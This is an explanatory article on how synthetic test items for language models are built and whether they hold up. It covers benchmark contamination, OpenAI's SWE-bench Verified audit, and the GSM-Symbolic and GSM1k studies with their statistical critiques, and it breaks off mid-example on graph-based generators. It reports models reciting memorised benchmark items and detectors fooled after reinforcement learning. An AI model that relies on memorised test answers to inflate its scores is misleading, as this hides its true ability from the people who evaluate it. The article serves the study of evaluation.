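# Synthetic test items for evaluating language models: how they are built and whether their results hold in real use

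## What synthetic test items are and why evaluators use them

A benchmark is a set of items that evaluators use to test a language model. Each item is a question or task, together with its correct answer or a rule for scoring the response. In GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths, each item is a short word problem with a numerical answer. A program compares the model's final number with the stored answer, and the score is the share of answers that match. People read this score as a measure of mathematical reasoning. Developers quote such scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to decide which training method worked.

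Most widely used benchmarks are public, so that anyone can inspect the items and repeat the measurement. But developers train models on text from the same internet, and the items can end up in the training data. Researchers call this contamination, a term that also covers close variants of the items, such as paraphrases. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare it to an exam on which two students both score 92%, one by reasoning through the questions and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand. An examiner can't tell the two apart from their marks alone. Evaluators of language models have the same problem, and they usually can't find out what a model was trained on.

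Evaluators now make test items that did not exist when the model's training ended. A synthetic item comes from a program, a template, a language model or a simulation, whereas a natural item is one that a person wrote or took from real work, records or user traffic. A synthetic probe is a set of synthetic items that tests one stated ability or behaviour. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 47.5% used synthetic examples to increase their size.

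### How test items reach the training data

Benchmark items enter training data most directly when a crawler collects the page or code repository that hosts them, along with their answers. Crawlers can also pick up parts of items elsewhere. People post solutions and discuss well-known problems on forums, and when a task comes from open-source software, the project's public history contains the fix and its release notes describe it. Some training sets contain paraphrased or translated benchmark items, which filters that look for matching strings of words tend to miss. Leakage through other models is the hardest to trace. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers fine-tune on large synthetic datasets that may resemble evaluation tasks. A model that has learned a benchmark's problems can include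 slightly altered versions of them in the exercises it writes to train another model.

Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by the defence it gets past, and argue that keeping a test set private stops only leaks of the items themselves. For example, private questions on clinical genetics might be written from published case reports. Those reports are in the web crawls used for training, so a model can answer from them without having seen the questions. A question that asks for a prediction becomes a test of memory once the training data extends past the event. A new word problem may follow a pattern so common in training data that a model can solve it without the reasoning the author intended to test. An agent, meaning a model that can run commands or browse the web, may find the answer during the test.

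*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested whether four public base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) would recite benchmark questions. Researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after the answer. Some models wrote out the following questions in the test set, in order, with the answers. An item counted as leaked only if the question, its options and the reference answer all matched. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 80.1% of GSM8K. One recited problem preserved a misspelling from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. The adjusted average could be too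 low, because a model might have solved some leaked items unaided, or too high, because it might have trained on other items without reciting them.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its items from real software work. Each starts from an issue, such as a bug report, already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. Hidden tests that fail on the old code check whether the change solves the problem, and others check that nothing else has broken. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these items and in August 2024 published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified, and scores on it became standard in model announcements.

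By February 2026 OpenAI had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. One concerns leaks, and the other is that many items were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 items, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and OpenAI judged 59.4% of them to have material flaws. In 35.5% of the audited items, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, but the issue never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description left out.

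OpenAI picked items that o3 struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 items, or 16%. That is still a large share when the best models were scoring 80.9% and it was unclear what their failures on the remaining fifth meant.

The other reason was memorisation. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve. In one, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the issue does not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentions that the parameter may have been added around version 4.1 of Django, the project the item concerns. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every item, over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some items, and Gemini did so from only an item's identification number.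 GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check for that, and people reviewed the strongest cases. The audit establishes that exposure happened but not its extent, since it gives no count of the items each model recalled.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the same questioning had turned up rarer and milder leaks. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. Human reviewers marked 249 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a more conservative process that combined AI agents with a researcher's final judgement marked 200. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models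 copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

Models had memorised less of the newer items, but the tests were still unsound. OpenAI explains that developers write GitHub issues and tests for one another, often in the middle of a long discussion, so these don't always work together as self-contained exam questions. This is a reason to write items specifically for evaluation even when nothing has leaked into training data.

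### How much exposure changes a score

Researchers have to train models with and without leaked test items to measure how the leak affects scores, because questioning a finished model cannot show what it would have scored without the leak. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, using MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with 5,000 test items. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text plus between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as poorly as models trained without the test set. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum.

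Even a single copy of the test set in the training data lowered the models' prediction error on the test text. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted that error, L, with the formula L = E + C₀·C^(−α), where C is the amount of computation spent on training, C₀ and α are fitted constants, and E is the error that would remain however much computation one added. With one copy, almost all the models had a lower error than the E estimated for data without the test set, which means that, according to the formula, no amount of training on such data would have matched them.

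When Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording, scores fell back to roughly zero, the same level as the clean models. This is the best experimental case for rewriting old items, since a small change was enough to expose a memorised answer. However, the models were very small. Clean models of this size cannot do competition maths at all, so there was no real ability for the memorised solutions to mix with, and the researchers accept that the thresholds may shift at larger scale.

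Other experiments found effects of exposure that persist after rewording. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, built 2,048 small database and Python tasks, each with four candidate values and an arbitrary private fact that determines which value is right. A model cannot deduce the fact, so it should score 25% if it has not seen it. Singh fine-tuned two copies of each model on opposite halves of the facts, so that for every task one copy had seen the fact and the other had not. Exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task, and by 3.2 to 10.3 points after paraphrasing. It is not very surprising that the effect persisted, because the paraphrase kept the link between each task and its private fact. An evaluator who rewords a benchmark question but keeps its answer likewise preserves a link that the model may have learned.

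In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied soft contamination, which is training on paraphrases or near-equivalents of test items, which text-matching filters miss. The researchers searched the open training data of the language model Olmo 3, covering all the later-stage datasets and a 1% sample of the pretraining text. They counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. For example, one item in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Its match in the training data is another list-flattening function with different variable names and a different method.

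By this standard, every MBPP item had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the items from CodeForces, a competitive-programming site. Standard filters caught few of them, and the most effective single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. The MBPP figure is probably so high partly because the exercises are ordinary tasks, such as flattening a list, that appear in any large body of Python code.

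To measure how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed reworded duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, into fine-tuning data. They used four duplicates of each item per 10,000 examples, a rate they had estimated from MBPP's duplicates in the Olmo data. In all three models they tried, accuracy on the other half of MuSR, which had no added duplicates, was 10 to 11 points higher than after clean fine-tuning. They call this shallow generalisation because the gains mostly stayed within the benchmark. The evidence that the gains stayed there is weaker. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the comparison test for MuSR, so a real gain might not have shown. In a separate experiment, duplicates of MBPP items also raised the score on HumanEval from 55% to 67%, which suggests that the model got better at programming in general.

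The gain on the untouched half is a problem for anyone designing new items. If practice on some members of a family raises scores on the rest, a fresh item from an old family is new only in the sense that the model hasn't seen that exact item. The same is true of fresh items from any public generator, because developers can train on its output.

### Why detectors do not settle the matter

Evaluators could instead keep the old benchmarks and test each model for contamination. Many detectors rely on models assigning higher probability to text they have trained on. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors on models they had fine-tuned on half the questions from six benchmarks. They scored each detector by how well it separated trained from untrained questions, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

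The best contamination detector averaged 89% immediately after one 7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on contaminated data, and a simple one based on the model's prediction error averaged 75%. Wang and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers, using only clean problems. The two detectors dropped to 80% and 61%, and after a longer run the simple one was close to chance. Most of the inflation in the benchmark score remained. The contaminated model averaged 45.6% after the reinforcement learning, compared with 40.5% for a model that had gone through the same stages with clean data.

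Wang and colleagues trace the concealment to a clipping step that many reinforcement-learning algorithms share. This step limits how much any one answer can change the model, which in their analysis brings the probabilities on seen and unseen questions closer together. Extra fine-tuning on clean data did not have that effect, which suggests that simple forgetting is not the explanation. When they contaminated an already capable reasoning model as the last step, almost every detector did no better than chance. A negative result from a detector is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model is clean.

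Benchmark authors can also add canary strings, unique markers that let developers find the items and filter them out of training data. Chen and colleagues observe that these markers don't stop a developer who wants to train on the items.

### Ways of making new items

A generator is the program or procedure that produces test items and their answers. If it makes random choices, a number called the seed determines them, so the same seed always gives the same item. The main methods differ in what they use as the generator.

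| Method | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Template | A fixed text has slots for names and numbers, and a rule computes the answer | "[Name] buys [x] boxes of [y] pencils and loses [z]. How many are left?" |
| Algorithm | A program constructs a problem and solves it | A random map of twelve towns, with the shortest route between two of them |
| Language model | A model rewrites an old item or writes questions about a document | A question about who may appeal a parking fine, from a town's parking rules |
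| Fresh source text | Evaluators use material that appeared after the model's training ended | A problem from last month's programming contest |
| Simulation | A program plays the setting or the person that the model has to deal with | A mock online shop where the model must return a pair of shoes |

Evaluators often combine recent text with questions written by a language model. For example, LatestEval, one of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues survey, uses a language model to write reading-comprehension questions about recent articles from sources such as the BBC.

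Compared with natural items, synthetic items offer more control, larger quantities and known answers. A generator can add one step to a problem and leave everything else unchanged, which evaluators can't do with old exam papers. It can also produce thousands of items at almost no cost. When a program builds the problem, it can calculate the answer too, which avoids annotator errors. Templates and algorithms offer all of these advantages, while other methods give some of them up for richer content. People who checked LatestEval's items found that about 10% were unanswerable or unfaithful to the source text. Evaluators who rely on fresh text must keep collecting it, and contest organisers may reuse old problems. A simulation can test a whole course of action rather than a single reply, but a simulated customer may not behave like a real one.

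The same features also create risks. Rules produce only the variety their author thought of, so the items can be narrow. The items may also contain a shortcut, a surface pattern that lets a model find the right answer without the ability being tested. For example, if the true statements in a generated logic puzzle are always longer than the false ones, a model can succeed by choosing the longer statements. The content can also be unlike anything users ask for.

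New items may also be harder than the old ones. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that candidates sit without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Replacing these with random numbers makes the arithmetic harder, and a model's score may fall even if it had not memorised the original items. An evaluator who does not control for difficulty cannot tell whether memorisation or harder arithmetic caused the drop.

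### Newness, validity and prediction

Three terms from the theory of testing are useful here. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. A driving test that consisted only of parking would have little construct validity, because driving requires other skills too. Criterion validity is the degree to which scores agree with, or predict, some outside measure, such as whether people who pass a driving test with high marks go on to have fewer accidents. (Bean and colleagues list the prediction of later performance separately, as predictive validity, but the check is of the same kind.) Reliability, as applied to a language model, is how consistently it succeeds over repeated attempts and small changes to a task. A driver who parks perfectly on Monday and hits the kerb on Tuesday is unreliable, even if they passed a test on Monday.

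Reports on synthetic probes often fail to separate the claims that the items are new, that they test the right thing, and that the score predicts real use, but each claim needs its own evidence. A driving examiner can invent a route that no candidate has practised, but it may contain no junctions, and even a route with every kind of junction may not predict who will crash in the rain. An evaluator can show that items are new by giving the date and method of their construction, although new items may still belong to old families of problems. Showing that they test the right thing requires an argument about their content and a search for shortcuts, and showing that the score predicts real use requires data from outside the test.

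Benchmarks in general often lack that last kind of evidence. In Bean and colleagues' review, 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity, and some of that evidence was only a suggestion that the design captured what users want. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the articles compared their results with a more realistic setting.

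## Grade-school maths problems rewritten from templates: GSM-Symbolic

GSM8K has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, which need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. OpenAI released it in 2021, and by mid-2024 the best models scored over 95%. To find out how much of this score came from memory, researchers at Scale AI and Apple gave models new problems of the same kind. Scale AI, which produces training data for AI developers, had people write its problems, while Apple generated its problems from templates.

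### GSM1k, the human-written twin

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, compared models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote to match GSM8K's difficulty, without help from any language model.

The researchers estimated the difficulty of a GSM8K problem by counting the calculations in its stored solution. To get a four-step problem, they showed an annotator three GSM8K problems with about four steps and asked for a new one. They requested problems of each length in the same proportions as in GSM8K. Other annotators then solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the new answer differed from the intended one. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this stage and 1,375 passed a further audit. The answers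 still tended to be slightly larger than GSM8K's. Language models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the researchers removed another 170 problems to match the two distributions of answers as closely as they could.

They also tested how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. Nineteen people who had not written any of the problems looked at groups of five, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and tried to pick out the one from GSM1k. They succeeded 21.83% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two language models with training data from before GSM8K scored about the same on both sets, but this is weak evidence because models that old solve very few such problems.

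In the revised version of the paper, models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude, lost little or none. Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. For example, Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 6% but still got more than half of GSM1k right.

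Memorisation explains only part of the gap. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test set tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was 0.36, and there were clear exceptions. One of the models with the largest gaps assigned that text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with rewards for correct solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that those rewards exposed it to GSM8K's reasoning but not its questions. Another possible cause of the gap is that developers release whichever version of a model scores best on the benchmark.

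Zhang and colleagues initially kept their problems private to prevent leaks. They think these problems have an advantage over templated ones, because changing the numbers in a problem covers only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

### How a template produces a question

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 random problems from GSM8K's test set into templates. For each problem, an annotator chose which parts could vary, gave each number a range, wrote down any conditions the numbers had to meet together, and turned the solution into a formula.

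One of these templates, which Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, reproduce in full, is about cooking. A woman can peel *a* onions a minute and sauté *b* onions in *t* minutes, and the question is how long she needs to peel and sauté *n* onions. The slots have these ranges:

- *a* is a whole number from 4 to 15
- *b* is a multiple of 5 from 20 to 50
- *t* is a whole number from 5 to 20
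- *n* is a multiple of 10 from 60 to 200

Both *a* and *b* must divide *n* exactly. The answer is n/a + (n/b) × t. The woman's name and the food are slots too, so the onions may become shrimps or clams.

Suppose the generator draws a = 8, b = 40, t = 12 and n = 120. Peeling takes 120/8 = 15 minutes. The onions make 120/40 = 3 batches, which take 3 × 12 = 36 minutes to sauté, so the answer is 15 + 36 = 51 minutes. With a = 7, peeling would take 17 and one-seventh minutes, which breaks the divisibility condition, so the generator has to draw again. The condition keeps the variants' answers whole numbers, as they are in GSM8K.

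Mirzadeh and colleagues used a program to check that no original value remained in the template's text, that the original values met the conditions, and that the formula gave the original answer. They read ten random variants from each template and, after testing all the models, reviewed any question that fewer than two models had solved. These checks are good at catching broken questions but less suited to showing whether the variants are as hard as the originals, which Zhang and colleagues had tested by timing people on both sets.

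### Scores on the variants

The researchers generated 50 variants from each template and arranged them into 50 sets, each containing one variant of every original problem. They tested 25 models, from open models with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Each prompt contained eight examples with worked solutions.

Scores varied between sets, even though the sets differed only in their names and numbers. Gemma2-9B, an open model from Google, scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst, and for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini the difference was about 15 points. Changing only the names produced less variation than changing the numbers.

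Mirzadeh and colleagues report that 21 of the 25 models did better on the originals than they typically did on the variants. Gemma2-9B fell from 87% to an average of 79.1%, and Phi-3.5-mini from 88% to 82.1%. GPT-4o barely changed, going from 95% to 94.9%. The researchers suggest contamination as one explanation. The pattern broadly agrees with GSM1k, where the gaps were also larger in small open models than in the strongest ones.

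Some entries in the results table look wrong. Five base models have the same average and standard deviation on the variants as their instruction-tuned versions. Gemma-7B and its tuned version both average 25.6%, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. This gives Gemma-7B the largest drop in the table, 24.4 points. When other researchers reran the test in 2026, Gemma-7B scored 48% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants, so the table probably repeats the tuned model's score by mistake.

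Mirzadeh and colleagues also made problems longer. One template asks for the price of a phone call whose rate drops after ten minutes. A longer version adds a clause with a second price drop, and the longest adds another with a discount for large bills. With one extra clause, Phi-3.5-mini's average fell from 82.1% to 64.8%, and with two it fell to 44.8%. The researchers took this accelerating decline as a sign that the models were matching patterns. However, they note that an extra clause does not always add exactly one step of reasoning, which makes the rate of decline hard to interpret. The scores of o1-preview hardly changed across the three versions, at 92.7%, 95.4% and 94.0%.

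### The irrelevant clause

Accuracy fell most on GSM-NoOp, a version in which each problem contains a statement that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, since small kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

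Adding an irrelevant clause to the problems cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy by more than 65%. GPT-4o dropped from 94.9% on the ordinary variants to 63.1%, and o1-preview from 92.7% to 77.4%. In one problem, a shopper buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and some paper at $19, and the text mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The total is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. Mirzadeh and colleagues also put eight solved variants of the same question in the prompt, all without the extra clause. This did not recover the loss for the models in their main comparison, although some weaker models improved a lot.

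GSM-Symbolic concludes that the models' reasoning "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching" than to true logical reasoning. It hypothesizes that models reproduce solution steps from their training data. For example, a model might have been trained on many problems that required subtracting damaged or missing fruit from the total, and might subtract when a similar phrase appears, even if the problem doesn't call for it.

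Another possible explanation is that the clauses were ambiguous. A person might also wonder why a maths problem mentions that five kiwis are small. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a March 2026 rerun of the test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic variants, of which 945 were usable. Accuracy on these fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then assessed whether a reasonable solver might use each clause in the calculation, and judged the clause irrelevant in only 117 questions. On those, the models' accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the losses was statistically distinguishable from zero.

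For example, the audit removed a clause saying that some of a basketball player's three-point baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers, which could change the total. It kept one saying that four of the boys in a problem are siblings of some of the girls. The audit makes the original drop much weaker evidence that models can't reason. But a language model chose the clauses, and it may have kept the ones that language models easily ignore. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the questions and a second auditing model kept 36%, though the drops were indistinguishable from zero under either selection. Testing people on the same questions, with and without the clauses, would be a better way to decide which clauses are misleading.

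### How much a score on 100 questions can vary

The evidence for a drop on ordinary variants has a different weakness, which is that each model's score on the originals comes from only 100 questions. If every question is an independent trial with the same chance of success p, the standard error of a score on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that gets 80% of 100 questions right, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 72% to 88%. If that model averages 75% on the variants, the difference is only slightly larger than one standard error. Generating more variants does not help much, because the uncertainty is in the score on the originals.

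Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made this argument in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), an article in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. They calculated intervals for the models' scores on the originals and found that the variation between sets was no larger than one would expect. For example, Gemma2-9B's scores on the 50 sets had a standard deviation of 3 points, while the formula predicts about 4. The highest and lowest of 50 draws from a normal distribution usually lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, so a gap of 12 or 13 points between the best and worst sets is ordinary.

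Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They had used a one-sample t-test to compare the scores on the 50 sets with the score on the original problems, and the difference was significant for most of the models they tested this way. That test treats the score on the original problems as exact. They accept that the results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions, and that they should have stated their own more clearly. But they do not think extensive statistical testing adds much to their main point.

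They object to treating each question as a trial with the same chance of success. A pupil who has mastered grade-school maths but knows no high-school maths would score 50% every time on a test with ten questions of each kind, although the formula predicts plenty of variation. Similarly, a model that really understood a problem would solve every version that differed only in the names. Gemma2-9B did not, even when it had solved the original.

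This is a reasonable objection to the formula. If a model always solved the same 80 templates and always failed the other 20, a standard error of 4 points would exaggerate the noise in the comparison. But inconsistency across variants shows that models are unreliable, not that they do worse on variants than on originals, which one would expect if they had memorised the originals. Testing for that drop in performance requires a method that allows templates to differ in difficulty.

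### The 2026 re-evaluation

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used such a method. They reran 20 of the 25 models on the 100 originals and 5,000 variants, leaving out OpenAI's four models and one that they could not get to work. For each model they fitted a generalised linear mixed model, which here is a regression that predicts whether an answer is correct:

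log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁V + u

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, and V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The term u is a random intercept that adjusts for how easy or hard each template is compared with the average. An original and its 50 variants share the same u, so the coefficient β₁ measures whether variants are harder than originals after accounting for differences between templates. The odds ratio is e^β₁, and a ratio of 0.5 means that the odds of a correct answer are half as high on variants as on originals.

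Długosz and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in β₁. For each model, they repeated the following procedure 2,000 times. They drew 100 templates at random from the original 100 with replacement, so a template could appear more than once, and refitted the regression on all the questions from those templates. The p-value is twice the share of the estimates that fall on whichever side of zero has fewer of them. Drawing whole templates matters because the 50 versions of the onion problem are not independent pieces of evidence.

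Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants than on the originals, and none did significantly better. At the usual 5% threshold, about one false positive would be expected on average if no model's accuracy had really changed. After a standard correction for testing many models, only phi-2's drop was still significant. Its accuracy fell from 60% on the originals to 39.7% on the variants, with an odds ratio of 0.23.

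Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the variants than on the originals, and the average fall across all 20 was 5.3 points. With only 100 originals, it is hard to confirm a fall of that size in any one model, so the lack of a confirmed drop in the other models does not show that they had none. The consistent direction suggests that the originals were easier for most of these models. However, all the models answered the same 100 originals, so anything that made those questions easier than the variants would lower every model's score on the variants, whether or not the model had memorised anything.

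### Larger numbers in the variants

Smaller numbers could make the original problems easier than the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they chose number ranges close to GSM8K's to test reasoning more than arithmetic. They had to widen the ranges a little to get enough variants that met the conditions.

GSM-Symbolic's published example of a template can produce larger numbers than the problem it was based on. In the original, a woman gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew, then buys a tube of bouncy balls that brings the total to 62, so the tube held 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls. The template draws each of the first three numbers from between 5 and 100, the total from between 100 and 500, and the answer from between 85 and 200. The ICLR Blogposts article points out that the template can't produce the original problem, because 62 and 14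 are outside the ranges for the total and the answer. The article also uses separate addition tests to estimate how the ranges affect accuracy. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in the problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges, and 86.6% with ranges around the original values. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points.

One variant has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and a total of 238, so the answer is 238 − 148 = 90. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 added the first three numbers and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158 and reported an error in the problem. The wrong sum is an arithmetic mistake and the reversed subtraction is closer to a reasoning mistake, but either alone would have made the answer wrong.

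Długosz and colleagues compared all the integers in the original problems with those in the variants, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It was 0.12, so for some cut-off value, the share of numbers up to that value differs by 12 percentage points between the two sets. The variants have larger numbers, and a shift this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues had looked mainly at the number of digits in the answers and judged that the range had not grown significantly.

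To measure how much arithmetic a question might demand, Długosz and colleagues defined a question's digit load as the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the integers in its text. Multiplying a number by ten adds 1 to the load. The original toy problem has a load of log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62 ≈ 5.1, and the variant above has log 71 + log 47 + log 30 + log 238 ≈ 7.4. The researchers added digit load to the regression for the eight models with a significant drop. For phi-2, each extra unit multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.76, so the toy variant's larger numbers alone would reduce its odds to a little over half those of the original.

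The table gives their results for the eight models, without the correction for testing many models.

| Model | Originals | Variants | p-value of the drop | p-value after controlling for digit load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87% | 79.4% | 0.013 | 0.239 |
| gemma-2-9b | 69% | 61.1% | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36% | 27.5% | 0.025 | 0.207 |
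| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 55% | 47.4% | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| gemma-2b | 19% | 12.0% | 0.030 | 0.081 |
| Mathstral-7B-v0.1 | 82% | 75.1% | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| gemma-7b-it | 31% | 22.8% | 0.043 | 0.133 |

After controlling for digit load, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. With the correction for multiple tests, only phi-2's drop remained significant. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59, so larger numbers plausibly explain a good part of its drop. For gemma-2b, it moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, so most of the drop remains, but the estimate is now too uncertain to be significant.

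Digit load is also a crude measure, because it ignores fractions, decimals and whether an addition requires carrying. Długosz and colleagues tested the effect of arithmetic more directly by asking the eight models to write a short Python function for each problem, then running the function to get the answer. Phi-2 now solved 63% of the originals, almost the same as before, and 66.6% of the variants, a rise of 27 points. This suggests that most of its trouble with variants had been calculation. The GSM1k result fits this explanation, since Zhang and colleagues had matched the size of the answers and phi-2 lost only 6% there, although the two studies used different prompts.

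Larger numbers did not account for the drops for gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, but the drops stopped being significant when Długosz and colleagues reworded the solved examples in the prompt. They think these two models were reproducing patterns from their training data, though they acknowledge that the models might just be very sensitive to format. None of the 20 models in the re-evaluation is recent or has more than 27 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

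### Searching for the hardest variants

GSM-Symbolic and the re-evaluation both used random variants. Mondorf and colleagues argue that this can make a model look more robust than it is, because a template can produce far more variants than anyone tests, and a random sample may miss the ones the model fails on. Their method, logic-preserving difficulty scaling, searches for variants that cause failures by changing only what goes into the template's slots, while keeping its formula and conditions.

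The search needs a measure of how difficult a variant is for a particular model. Mondorf and colleagues first collected 200 responses in which the model had correctly solved other variants of the same template. For each response they averaged the model's internal activations at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, and they fitted a normal distribution to these averages. The difficulty of a new variant is the distance of the model's response from that distribution:

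d = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the average activation for the new response, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the average activations for correct responses. A large distance means the response is unlike the model's usual correct solutions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM-Symbolic templates, a randomly chosen wrong response had a larger distance than a randomly chosen correct one 80% of the time.

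The search starts from one version of a problem and changes one slot at a time. It keeps the 16 variants with the largest distances, changes those in the same way, and continues for 15 rounds. Mondorf and colleagues applied it to seven models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 series. These are mostly newer than the open models in the original study, but much less capable than the best models of 2026.

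Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy was 17.6% lower across all the variants that the search explored than on the original GSM8K problems, compared with 9.7% lower on the same number of random variants. Random variants lowered Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct's accuracy by only 2.2%, but the search found variants that lowered it by 9.0%. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was the most robust, with a drop of 2.3% under the search, but it solved only about 42% of the variants in the hardest 5%.

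These problems were deliberately selected, so the results don't estimate how often a model would fail on problems people actually ask. The search also doesn't separate reasoning from arithmetic. Mondorf and colleagues read the responses and found that those at medium distances typically contained small calculation errors, while those at large distances often went badly wrong throughout. A search that can change the numbers may find large or awkward ones, a difficulty that also affected the comparison between GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic.

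They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on worked solutions to variants it had failed, then tested it on templates kept out of the training set. Its accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.9% after training on the easiest third of its failures, and to 83.0% after training on the hardest third. Training on some templates therefore raised scores on others, much as Spiesberger and colleagues found with untouched MuSR items.

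## Problems computed by algorithm with adjustable difficulty: BeyondBench and the Tower of Hanoi dispute

An algorithm can generate the steps that solve a problem, whereas a template fixes them in advance. The algorithm builds a calculation or a puzzle, then produces both the question and the answer from it. Its author can also choose the number of steps, and evaluators make the problems harder by increasing that number until models start to fail.

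### Building a problem from a graph

*DyVal* (2023), an early generator for testing language models, builds problems on directed acyclic graphs, which are points joined by arrows such that following the arrows never leads back to the same point. In an arithmetic problem, the first points hold numbers, and each later point applies an operation to the values that lead into it.

For example, a generator could build a small graph like this:

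1. It draws 6 and 4 and adds them, which gives 10.
2. It draws 3 and multiplies the 10 by it, which gives 30.
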